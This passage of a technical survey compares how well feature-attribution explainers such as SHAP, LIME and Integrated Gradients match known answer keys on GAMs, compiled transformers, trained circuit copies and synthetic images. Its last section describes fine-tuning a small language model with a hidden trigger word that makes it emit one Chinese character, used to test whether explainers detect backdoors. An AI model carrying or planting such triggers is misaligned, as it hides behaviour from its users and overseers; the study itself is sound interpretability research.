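The second experiment compared GAMs with additive networks on three real datasets: Boston house prices, reoffending (COMPAS) and repayment of home-equity loans (FICO). The errors below are cosine distances from the ground truth, so 0 is perfect and 2 means the explanation points in exactly the opposite direction. Carmichael and Scheirer did not run SHAPR on datasets with categorical features.

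| Dataset and model | SHAP | SHAPR | PDP | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 |
| Boston, network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.000 | – | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 |
| COMPAS, network | 0.001 | – | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 |
| FICO, GAM | 0.003 | – | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| FICO, network | 0.001 | – | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 |

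Kendall's tau is a rank correlation that is easy to work out by hand from a table like this. It takes every pair of explainers and subtracts the share of pairs that change order from the share that keep it:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

On Boston, seven of the ten pairs keep their order between the GAM and the network, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.40.

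| Dataset | Tau, all explainers | Tau without SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.40 | 0 |
| COMPAS | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| FICO | 0.33 | −0.33 |

SHAP accounts for most of the moderate agreement in the first column. If SHAP came first on both models and the other explainers were ranked at random, tau would still average 0.40 with five explainers and 0.50 with four. Without SHAP, six of the twelve pairs of explainers across the three datasets keep their order, which is the number expected by chance.

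The changes in rank showed some pattern. LIME came second on all three networks, but on the GAMs it was last, second and third. PDP dropped at least one place from GAM to network on every dataset. A developer who found SHAP too slow (it took about 18 hours on the synthetic formulas, against 6 for LIME) and used the FICO GAM to choose a replacement would pick PDP, which has the lowest error there. On the FICO network, PDP's error is 0.761, about four times LIME's. These results show that choosing an explainer by its error on a GAM can lead to a much worse choice for a network. They are thin evidence for a general pattern, because there are only three datasets and no indication of how much the errors would vary if the models were trained again.

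The GAMs were generally harder to explain than the networks. Carmichael and Scheirer say that this held for all the explainers, but in their table SHAPR did better on the Boston GAM than on the network, and SHAP did slightly better on the COMPAS GAM. LIME's error, however, was about four to thirteen times as large on the GAMs as on the networks. It would therefore have been wrong here to assume that explainers do at least as well on white-box models as on networks, even though the networks had the same additive structure as the GAMs.

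They still make the usual argument that an explainer's failure on white boxes predicts its failure on black boxes, because ordinary networks have more interactions and more complicated ones. The results on synthetic formulas support the part about interactions, but the comparison of GAMs with networks doesn't support a simple ordering of models from easy to hard to explain.

### SHAP was bound to win

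SHAP's first place is less informative than it looks, because it follows from the way the test works. Take a group $G$ of features that interact only with each other, and let $f_G$ be the part of the model that uses them. Features outside the group make no difference to $f_G$. If SHAP fills in unknown features independently of the known ones, the Shapley values in the group add up to the difference between $f_G$ for this input and its average. The researchers add the average back before comparing, so

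$$\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i+E[f_G]=f_G(x_G)$$

The right-hand side is the ground truth, so exact SHAP values would get a perfect score on every model in the study, whether a formula, a GAM or a network. This depends on the models being additive in separate groups and on MatchEffects comparing only the totals.

SHAP's remaining errors must come from the calculation. KernelSHAP only estimates Shapley values, and the researchers gave it a summary of the data instead of every case. On one formula with two interacting features, its average cosine distance was 0.492, where exact values would have given zero. That formula divides by a feature that can be close to zero, so a few cases may have dominated the average. Calculation errors like these could well carry over to networks, since they depend on the number of features and the shape of the function.

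The correction for averages also gave SHAP and SHAPR an advantage. Moving a constant from one effect to another in an additive model doesn't change any output. If the bank rewrites its points system as (2 × income − 20) + (20 − 3 × debts), every applicant's score stays the same, but the key for the applicant with an income of 5 and debts of 4 changes from +10 and −12 to −10 and +8. The average true contributions are now −8 and +14. Adding them to SHAP's values of −2 and −6 gives −10 and +8, which matches the key exactly. LIME's weights times the feature values are still +10 and −12, which gives a cosine distance of 1.98, close to the maximum of 2.

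SHAP is given the constants from the true effects, while LIME cannot recover them. Carmichael and Scheirer noticed that some explanations had the right shape but were too high or too low throughout, which such constants would produce. A GAM and a network trained on the same data can also divide the constants differently among their effects, which might be enough to change the order of LIME, MAPLE and PDP. Comparing all the explanations with effects centred on zero would show how much of the change in ranking remains.

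SHAPR did worse than SHAP on the synthetic data, even though the features were independent and the two methods should in theory have given the same values. This suggests that SHAPR's estimates were poor. In the Boston data, the features are correlated and SHAPR's values are close to observational Shapley values. These are true to the data rather than to the model, so they score lower against the key.

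One proxy for faithfulness is how closely an explainer's contributions add up to the model's output, which a user can check even on an opaque network. A close match makes the explanation look plausible. On FICO, the rank correlation between this proxy and true faithfulness was 0.2 for the GAM and 0.8 for the network. On COMPAS, it was 0.8 for the GAM and 1.0 for the network. These correlations come from only four explainers and could easily shift, but they give no reason to assume that a proxy works equally well on both kinds of model.

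### A reversal between two tree-based models

Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage concluded that EXS is more accurate than LIRME on one white-box model, a single decision tree, but less accurate on another, LambdaMART. EXS and LIRME are relatives of LIME that explain how a search engine ranks documents. LambdaMART builds a series of trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The single tree had a depth of 4, and the LambdaMART model had three trees of depth 20.

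Their figures for LambdaMART are less clear. The table uses both of their keys, one based on changes in node value and the other on split counts. Higher scores are better throughout. AUC here measures how well an explanation identifies the key's most important features.

| Measure on LambdaMART | LIRME, node-value key | EXS, node-value key | LIRME, split-count key | EXS, split-count key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
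| AUC | 0.567 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0.595 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.142 | 0.135 |
| Euclidean similarity | 0.819 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.730 |

EXS has the higher AUC with both keys, which contradicts the conclusion that LIRME wins on every measure. Their rank correlations differ by only 0.002, a gap that chance could produce even with 1,963 test documents, because the correlations vary by about 0.16 from document to document.

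Euclidean similarity does show a reversal. With the node-value key, EXS led by 0.848 to 0.825 on the single tree, and LIRME led by 0.819 to 0.743 on LambdaMART. The second gap is too large to dismiss as noise. But Euclidean similarity depends on the size of the numbers, and LIRME explains a document's score, while EXS explains how far that score falls below the top document's score, as a fraction of the top score. The single tree and LambdaMART also put their scores on different scales, so a change of units alone might change the winner.

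LambdaMART was also a weak model, scoring 0.066 on a standard measure of ranking quality that goes up to 1. The study used two models on one dataset, and neither was a neural network, so it provides very little evidence about transfer to networks. The reversal it reports depends on which similarity measure is used, which is a reason for caution about other reported reversals.

### When the network has no answer key

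*OpenXAI* covers more datasets and includes ordinary neural networks, but it has true scores only for its logistic regressions, where the model's weights serve as those scores. The networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. To test explainers on them, the benchmark adds a little random noise to the features an explainer ranks highest and measures the average change in the predicted probability. It repeats this for different numbers of top features and combines the results into a score called PGI, where higher is better. A companion score, PGU, measures the change when noise is added to the features the explainer ranks as unimportant, so lower is better.

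The results for Adult, a census dataset used to predict high incomes, show all three kinds of score:

| Explainer | Rank correlation with the key, logistic regression | PGI, logistic regression | PGI, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 0.124 | 0.230 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 0.124 | 0.230 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.124 | 0.233 |
| LIME | 0.876 | 0.126 | 0.230 |
| Gradient times input | 0.215 | 0.062 | 0.071 |
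| SHAP | 0.319 | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| Random numbers | 0.003 | 0.043 | 0.069 |

The perfect scores are built in. If $p$ is the probability predicted by a logistic regression, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j}=p(1-p)\,w_j$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive and the same for every feature, so the gradient ranks the features in the same order as their weights, with the right signs. SmoothGrad's averaging changes the common factor but not the order.

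Integrated Gradients normally multiplies the average gradient along the path from the baseline by the distance from the baseline, which on a logistic regression would give something closer to weight times value. *OpenXAI* switched that multiplication off and tested only the average gradient, which here is again a multiple of the weights. With the usual definition, Integrated Gradients would probably have scored close to gradient times input, whose rank correlation was 0.215. The perfect score is therefore not a reason to use standard Integrated Gradients on a network, because it comes from a test of a different method.

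On the logistic regressions, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME score higher on PGI than SHAP and gradient times input for seven of the eight datasets. The same division appears on the network for six of those seven. This ranking therefore carries over fairly well from a white-box model to an opaque network, though PGI is only a proxy.

Much of this agreement comes from the test itself. Small random changes favour explainers that report slopes, as in the life-expectancy experiment of Han and colleagues, and they can do so on a network too, even when those explainers are no more faithful than the others. SHAP did no better than random numbers on the Adult network, but this does not show that its values there were random, because SHAP measures something different from what the test scored.

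The networks may also have been close to linear. On six of the eight datasets their accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of the logistic regression's, and on three of those the logistic regression was slightly better. Similar accuracy doesn't prove this, because two equally accurate models can compute different functions. But the division partly failed on the synthetic dataset, where the network had its largest advantage (90.3% against 81.8%). Integrated Gradients scored 0.102 on that network, below gradient times input at 0.109. However, the division held on Pima, a diabetes dataset where the network was 8.4 points more accurate.

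The German Credit results show most clearly why the two kinds of score need to be kept separate. On the logistic regression, all six explainers had a PGI of 0.026, even though the plain gradient's rank correlation with the key was perfect and SHAP's, as noted earlier, was about zero. PGU did separate them, by 0.035 to 0.040. On the network, SHAP and gradient times input came out ahead on PGI, with 0.063 and 0.065 against 0.056 for the plain gradient and LIME, but nobody knows whether they were also more accurate.

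PGI can even score a wrong feature ranking above the correct one. On the Adult logistic regression, LIME scored 0.126 and the gradient 0.124, although the gradient ranked the features perfectly and LIME did not. One reason may be that the test adds noise to continuous features but flips yes-or-no features at random, so a feature's weight doesn't measure exactly how much disturbing that feature will change the output.

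Rankings on another proxy in the same benchmark carried over less well. This proxy measures how much an explanation changes, relative to the output, when the input changes very slightly. Integrated Gradients was the most stable explainer on all eight logistic regressions, but on only four of the eight networks. On the other four, the plain gradient or gradient times input had better averages, though some of the gaps are small compared with their margins of error. Whether a ranking carries over can therefore depend on the proxy, even with the same explainers, models and datasets.

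### An answer key drawn from the data

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, scored 16 explainers on networks against correct answers taken from the images. They placed Tetris-like T and L shapes on noisy backgrounds of 64 by 64 pixels, and the models had to tell two classes of image apart. In the correct answers, only the pixels of the shapes matter.

In the easiest task, a T appears near the top left or an L near the bottom right, and a linear model can tell them apart. In the second, the shapes stay in the same places but multiply the brightness of the background instead of adding to it. In the third, they move and rotate. In the fourth, both shapes appear in every image, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. The last three tasks need non-linear models, so the logistic regression was used only on the first. A fully connected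 network and a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, were used on all four.

No explainer was best in every case. On the linear task, most scored about as well on the networks as on the logistic regression. On the other tasks, Clark and colleagues found little consistency between the two networks. Explanations of the convolutional network were better when the pieces moved, while those of the fully connected network were relatively better when the pieces stayed in place.

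PatternAttribution, the method designed to solve the kitchen-scales example, shows how a ranking can change with the task. It and the related method PatternNet did well on the linear task and best of all when both pieces were always present, but they did worse when the pieces moved. Both methods learn from the whole dataset what the signal looks like, which is easier when the signal is always in the same place.

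The linear task is the only direct comparison here between a white-box model and deep networks, and its results are favourable. But it is the task that least requires a deep network to compute anything a linear model doesn't. The other tasks change both the problem and the model, so either could cause a drop in scores.

It is also unclear whether these scores measure how faithfully a method explains the network. When neighbouring background pixels are correlated, a good model can use the pixels next to a piece to subtract the noise. A faithful explanation would highlight those pixels and lose points for it. On such backgrounds, a simple edge-detection filter outscored nearly all the explainers in the tasks with moving or paired pieces. The filter does not use the model, so a method can score well against this answer key without explaining anything about the network.

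The networks also differed in accuracy. When the pieces moved over uncorrelated noise, the fully connected network was right 88.9% of the time and the convolutional network 100%. Clark and colleagues reduced the effect of this difference by scoring only explanations of images that every suitable model classified correctly. But a network can reach the right class for a poor reason, and a faithful explanation of it would then score badly.

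### From one opaque network to another

If the ranking of explainers changes from one opaque network to the next, no single white-box test can predict it for all of them. It is hard to say how much the ranking changes, because comparisons between opaque networks rely on proxies. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Duan and colleagues in which the ranking of eight explainers varied markedly between architectures, datasets and scoring methods.

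Elangovan and Ting's own experiment used three convolutional networks that classify chest X-rays. They made heat maps with two explainers, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, at an early and a late stage of training, and measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped. They used only images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
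|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

Changing the explainer swaps only the top two networks and leaves ResNet50V2 last, although the paper describes this as a complete reversal. The explainers rank in the same order on all three networks, with LayerCAM ahead.

LayerCAM's lead doesn't mean it is more accurate. The networks' weights changed between the two stages, so a faithful heat map might have to change as well. An explainer that always highlighted the middle of the image would get a perfect overlap of 1. The experiment supports the advice in the title, that a claim about stability should name the explainer. Its only evidence about rankings is that two explainers kept the same order across three networks of the same general type.

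*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) included a wider range of networks. Its benchmark applies 20 proxy metrics to 17 explainers, using ordinary images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. Each kind of data was tested with two convolutional networks and one transformer, an architecture in which every part of the input can influence every other part directly. Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, six robustness to small changes, and three simplicity.

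The metrics often ranked the same explainer differently. Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks that different metrics gave an explainer were closer together than random ranks would be. They usually were for KernelSHAP and two related methods, but for four others, including DeepLIFT and gradient times input, they were significantly closer in only about 27% of cases. The metrics disagreed roughly as much on convolutional networks as on transformers.

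That result is about how much the metrics disagree, and the explainers could still rank differently on different architectures. The benchmark's overall rankings can't show whether they do, because Klein and colleagues combine the scores from all the architectures before ranking. They do this to make the rankings more reliable, which is sensible for someone who wants one general recommendation. A developer who wants to know whether a ranking carries over would need separate rankings for each type of network.

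Explainers also disagree with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 said they almost always use several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then compared six explainers on eight models, ranging from logistic regression to deep networks, and found disagreement across types of model and data. Most participants either resolved disagreements by rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite explainer, or didn't know what to do.

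Some of that disagreement arises even if every explainer is right. Krishna and colleagues' measures include the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and the share that also have the same sign in both. In the points system, the gradient is +2 for income and −3 for debt, and the SHAP values are −2 and −6. Both explanations are exact, and they rank the same features in the same order, so they agree fully by the first measure. They agree on only half the features by the second, because the signs for income differ. So if explainers disagree more on networks than on simple models, they haven't necessarily become less accurate, but they can't all match the same answer key.

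## Can a deep network be given reasoning that is known in advance?

Testers can know a deep network's reasoning in advance if they build it in deliberately. They can be most certain of the reasoning if they choose every weight by hand, but ordinary training would hardly ever produce such a network. Training a network as usual on data with a planted clue is the most natural method, but testers then know little more than that the network uses the clue. Networks compiled from programs, networks trained to copy a program, and networks trained on artificial pictures fall between these extremes.

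### Weights set by hand

The molecule detectors in *WOMBAT* have hand-set weights. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) also set weights by hand, but for simpler networks that take a table row as input. Each network performs one operation, much as a unit test checks one function in a program. One adds up weighted features, another computes a logical AND, and a third lets one feature cancel another. Anyone can check such a network by reading its weights, and it makes no errors on the data supplied with it.

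To see how the cancelling test works, suppose a bank gives two points for every $10,000 of income, unless a flag marks the income as unverified. A single neuron can do this:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(2\times\text{income}-1000\times\text{flag})$$

An applicant with an income of 5 gets 10 points without the flag and none with it. In the answer key, income gets +10, the points it would add if there were no flag, and the flag gets −10, the points it takes away. The plain gradient is zero for both features because the neuron is off. Integrated Gradients starts from zero income and no flag and raises both together, but the neuron stays off throughout, so it also returns zero for both. The Shapley values are +5 for income and −5 for the flag, because they average over the two orders in which the features can be added, and income adds 10 points when it is added before the flag and nothing when it is added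 after.

The table shows the mean squared errors on this test and a second one, in which a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a continuous feature. Lee and colleagues also trained networks with three hidden layers on the same data.

| Explainer | Cancelling, hand-set | Cancelling, trained | Changing weight, hand-set | Changing weight, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
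| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the gradient methods' poor scores on the hand-set cancelling network to vanishing gradients, but the answer key is partly responsible. It adds income first and the flag second. If the flag were added first, it would change nothing because there would be no income to cancel, and income would then change nothing because the flag would already be there. The right answer would be 0 and 0, exactly what the gradient methods return. The key for the second test does add the yes-or-no feature first, and on that test the gradient methods score perfectly, while exact Shapley values would lose points. Shapley Value Sampling therefore scores higher than Integrated Gradients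 on one test and lower on the other at least partly because the two keys add features in different orders, as do the two decision trees for the same loan rule.

An applicant would probably learn more from +10 and −10 than from two zeros, because they would see that verifying the income would help. That is a good reason to prefer the first explanation, but it doesn't make the zeros an incorrect description of the network. KernelSHAP's score is easier to interpret. The method estimates the same values as Shapley Value Sampling, so most of the gap between 0.470 and 0.055 must be calculation error.

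Training changed the scores of the input-output explainers much less than those of the gradient methods, as one would expect if the trained networks computed nearly the same function in a different way. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancelling over many neurons, so the gradients don't all vanish together. However, the trained networks learned the cancelling rule imperfectly (their outputs had a mean squared error of 0.160), so the key may no longer be right for them.

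The certainty of hand-set weights also helped expose a software bug, in a test where some features have no effect on the predicted class. DeepLIFT should give those features no credit, but its error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. On the trained networks, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so the bug would have gone unnoticed.

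Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) grant in *AttributionLab* that synthetic settings like these may look primitive, but value them as a controlled laboratory for checking explainers before anyone relies on them. Such a laboratory can catch errors like the Captum bug.

### Programs turned into weights

Setting weights by hand gets tedious for networks with many steps. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, automated it with a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Their main example reads a string of letters and reports, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x's. For the string "x a c x" it works like this:

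| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| Is the letter an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions to average | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

The compiler first builds a graph of the program's steps and lists the values each step can produce. It then turns each step into a block of weights. The question "is this letter an x?" concerns one position at a time, so it becomes an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. The averaging combines positions, so it becomes an attention head, which moves information between them. Finally, the compiler assigns the blocks to layers and writes out the weight matrices.

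A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position, and every layer reads from that list and adds to it. In this network the list has 14 entries, of which twelve describe the input, one records whether the letter is an x, and one holds the output. Attention heads normally give every position some weight, so the compiler makes the differences between the positions' scores very large. At the third position, the head then gives a weight of almost exactly ⅓ to each of the first three letters and practically none to the fourth. Two of the network's four blocks do nothing and exist only because the architecture requires them.

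The tester therefore knows every step and where it happens, which is what a method that explains mechanisms needs to find. To define the correct feature attribution, however, the tester must still choose whether to replace a letter or delete it. For example, the output at the last position is ½. If the tester replaces the "a" with a "c", the output stays the same, so the "a" has no importance. If the tester deletes the "a", two of the three remaining letters are x's and the output rises to ⅔, so the "a" was lowering it.

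Compiled networks are also unusually easy to read. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own entries in the list, whereas trained networks often pack many features into overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. An explainer might do well only because it can look up the right entry. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat passing as a minimum requirement, but add that a good method could conceivably fail if it relies on something that only real networks have.

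The researchers tried to make their networks more natural by training a projection that compresses each position's list of numbers, keeping the other weights fixed. For the x-counting program, six numbers per position worked about as well as 14. Compression worked less well for a program that sorts numbers. The compressed network was right almost every time, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It seems to have stored each item's destination as a single number instead of using a separate entry for each possible destination. After even this small amount of training, the program no longer described the network exactly.

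### Training a network to match a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train networks while forcing them to follow a known circuit. Their collection, *InterpBench*, contains 86 small transformers, 85 of which copy compiled programs, including the x-counting program.

The first step is to decide which part of the new network should do what. The MLP in the first layer has to identify which letters are x's, and one attention head in the second layer has to do the averaging. The network also has heads with no role in the program.

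The next step is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another. Suppose the network is processing "x a c x". The trainer also runs it on "a x x a", records the first-layer MLP's output, and copies that into the run on "x a c x". If this MLP carries the information about x's, the later layers should now behave as if the x's were in the second and third positions. The same swap in the program gives 0, ½, ⅔ and ½, and training penalises any other output. A network that had counted the x's outside this MLP would still output 1, ½, ⅓ and ½.

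That penalty alone leaves a loophole, because the spare parts might still do some of the work. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activity of a spare part and penalise the network if its output changes. With the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, the total is

$$\mathcal L=\ell\big(P_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\,N_{\Pi(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\big)+\ell\big(y_b,\,N_{U\leftarrow s}(b)\big)+\ell\big(y_b,\,N(b)\big)$$

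Here $P$ is the program, $N$ is the network, $b$ is the input and $s$ is the second input, which supplies the swapped activity. $V$ is a variable in the program, $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the network that should carry it, $U$ is a spare part of the network, $y_b$ is the right output, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch. The weights of the terms vary by task, and training for the first models used the terms in turn instead of adding them up.

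Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until every swap in the validation data had the intended result. In these models, swapping a spare part changed the output at most 9% of the time, and most spare parts had no effect. When they trained without the penalty for spare parts, some of these parts had large effects.

The models did less well on a harsher check, in which the researchers set every part outside the circuit to its average activity at once. This should do no harm if only the circuit matters. Two of the 16 models still gave the right output every time. The x-counting model's output was never within 0.05 of the correct value. About 84% of its outputs were within 0.25, but an error of 0.25 is large for a fraction between 0 and 1.

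Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many parts at once can disrupt any network. But training had swapped only one spare part at a time, so the spare parts could have learned to stand in for one another. To discourage this, the group trained the 69 models it added later to withstand swaps of a random selection of the spare parts, about half of them on average.

So the tester knows which part carries which variable, at least under the kind of swap used in training, but not how that part does its calculation, because the training doesn't fix the workings inside a head or an MLP. This is still enough for some purposes. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, traced 163 components of 84 *InterpBench* models back to the programs and labelled each with its role. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025)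 trained a similar model for their benchmark, *MIB*.

To check whether these networks look more natural than compiled ones, Gupta and colleagues compared histograms of weights for the x-counting task. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence from a naturally trained network was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the one trained to match the program. The difference is large, but it comes from one task, and a histogram shows only how common each size of weight is. Shuffling a network's weights at random would destroy what it had learned without changing the histogram.

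Gupta and colleagues also compared how the networks behave when parts are removed. They used ACDC, a method for finding circuits that selects which parts of a network to keep, with a threshold controlling how many it rejects. They removed the rejected parts at different thresholds and recorded the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the average correlation with natural networks was 0.80 for the trained copies and 0.57 for the compiled networks. Copies trained without the penalty for spare parts were slightly closer to natural networks by both measures (0.12 and 0.86). Gupta and colleagues consider these last differences too small to support a claim, though the differences are consistent with stricter control making a network less natural.

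The copies are still odd in other ways. Each does one small task, whereas a language model does many. Their gradients were also very small, perhaps because training continued until the copies were perfect, and this could put gradient-based explainers at a disadvantage they wouldn't have on other networks.

### Birds with removable parts

Another approach controls the data instead of imposing a mechanism. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created the artificial birds that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues later used. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, wings and a tail, and each part comes in three to nine versions. Of the 2,592 possible combinations, Hesse and colleagues picked 50 at random to be species. They made 50,000 training images and 500 test images, varying the viewpoint, lighting and background objects.

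As in that later work, the answer key for a part's importance is the drop in the network's score when the tester removes that part. The importance an explainer assigns to the beak is the sum of its attributions over the beak's pixels. The training data include birds with missing parts, so a beakless bird is within the training distribution. When several species fit the parts that remain, the training target divides the probability equally among them.

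This avoids the strange inputs that make deletion tests on photographs hard to interpret. The tester knows how the network responds to each removal, but not how it recognises birds. Hesse and colleagues state that their test of single parts assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately, which the real model may not do.

The assumption is strong for these birds because their parts are highly redundant. The 50 species use so few of the 2,592 possible combinations that few species differ in only one part. In a random selection of this size, about 96% of species would still be identifiable without their eyes and about 86% without their tails. If the key used probabilities, it would therefore often assign no importance to a part that the network was using, as in the earlier example of the wings and the beak. Hesse and colleagues instead use the network's raw score, before it is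 converted to a probability. This score can still fall when a part is removed, but it is not guaranteed to fall in proportion to how much the network was using that part.

In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to other kinds of data. They reduced the birds to white silhouettes on black, which left 47 species that differ in shape. They then turned each silhouette into a time series by recording the distance from a fixed centre to points along the outline, so a missing wing changes part of the series. They tested nine explainers, counting two versions of T-SHAP, a variant of SHAP for time series, but did not test every explainer on every kind of data. In the table, a similarity of 1 is a perfect match with the key, and guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5.

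| Explainer | Alters the input? | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, AUC | Time series, similarity | Time series, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Yes | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | Yes | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| KernelSHAP | Yes | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.500 |
| T-SHAP, windows | Yes | – | – | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| T-SHAP, regions | Yes | – | – | 0.386 | 0.490 |
| Integrated Gradients | No | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | – |
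| DeepLIFT | No | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | – |
| Plain gradient | No | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | – |

The ninth explainer, LORE, appears only in the tests on tabular data described earlier.

A key based on removing parts may favour explainers that also remove things. An explainer that removed the same parts, one at a time, would use the same formula as the key and get a perfect score, whatever the network was doing. None of the nine works quite like that. LIME and KernelSHAP switch off patches of the image, often several at once, and RISE hides random areas, so they can get the parts wrong.

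On the silhouettes, explainers that alter the input did no better on similarity. The gradient methods scored slightly higher, though their scores varied so much from image to image (a standard deviation of about 0.43 around a mean of 0.38) that many must have been close to 0 or 1. LIME and KernelSHAP scored much higher than the others on AUC, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute to the software both methods used to divide an image into patches. It easily separates a white bird from a black background, so both methods found the bird. That is enough for a high AUC, even though neither method identified which parts of the bird mattered.

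The time series can't settle the question, because every explainer tested on them alters the input. But altering the input isn't enough for a good score, since KernelSHAP's similarity was almost zero. KernelSHAP treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature, while the key removes a whole wing or tail at once. This can't be the whole explanation, because LIME also treated the steps separately and scored 0.442. The model was also a linear classifier on top of random filters, not a deep network, and its F1 score was 0.63.

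The size of the change may matter more than whether the explainer makes one. The plain gradient scored best on the tabular data, where the key lowers a feature by only one small step. A key that removes a whole feature would measure something different, and another method could well score best against it.

### Planted shortcuts

The last approach uses ordinary training and often ordinary photographs. The tester adds a clue that predicts the label, confirms that the network relies on it, and checks whether explainers identify it. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced an early version that pasted objects onto scenes. A network trained to classify scenes should rely less on the pasted object than one trained to classify objects. The test only compares two networks, but it showed that some explainers tend to mark unimportant features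 as important. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) used a similar idea, tying labels to the backgrounds of images.

A network may ignore a planted clue if the original image already gives the answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevent this by weakening the link between the original images and their labels. In the simplest case, a tester could relabel a set of X-rays by tossing a coin and then stamp a small watermark on those labelled "ill". On new images made in the same way, a network that ignores the watermark should be right about half the time. If it is right 95% of the time, it must be using the watermark, and the tester knows which pixels the watermark changed. The reasoning is sound, but it requires labels that have little to do with the picture, and it doesn't establish exactly how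 much credit the rest of the image deserves.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined whether an explanation would reveal a planted clue to somebody who didn't know what to look for. They trained networks that verifiably relied on such clues, and tested feature attributions, concept-based explanations and explanations based on influential training examples. None was effective when the clue was unknown, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

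A heat map can fail in this way and still be faithful. It can correctly mark the background without showing that the blur is what matters, because it shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. They also found, more damagingly, that feature attributions sometimes indicated that a network depended on a clue when it didn't.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, stating in its full title that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown clues. It evaluates explainers by comparing their explanations of networks that have learned a clue with their explanations of networks that haven't. This is a reasonable way to measure whether an explanation contains any sign of the clue. But a user with one suspect network has no clean copy to compare it with, so they might not notice a difference that the test detects.

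Lee and colleagues planted a shortcut in pictures of shapes on textured backgrounds. When certain shapes usually came with certain backgrounds, convolutional networks learned to use the background, and Integrated Gradients put 53% of its attribution on the shape. It put 95% there when the training pictures were balanced, with every combination equally common, so it did respond to the shortcut. For transformers trained on the balanced pictures, the figure was only 68%. Lee and colleagues suggest that transformers attend less to local detail. If so, Integrated Gradients may have correctly shown that these networks used the background, and the expected answer, with nearly all the attribution on the shape, was wrong.

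They also fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, so that both answer any prompt containing the trigger word "Bumfuzzle" with a single Chinese character. One version still solves about half of a set of school maths problems, much like the original model. The other, which was trained harder on the trigger, solves only 8%. The scores below are higher when an explainer gives a larger share of its positive credit to the trigger word.

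| Explainer | Version that kept its abilities | Version trained harder |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

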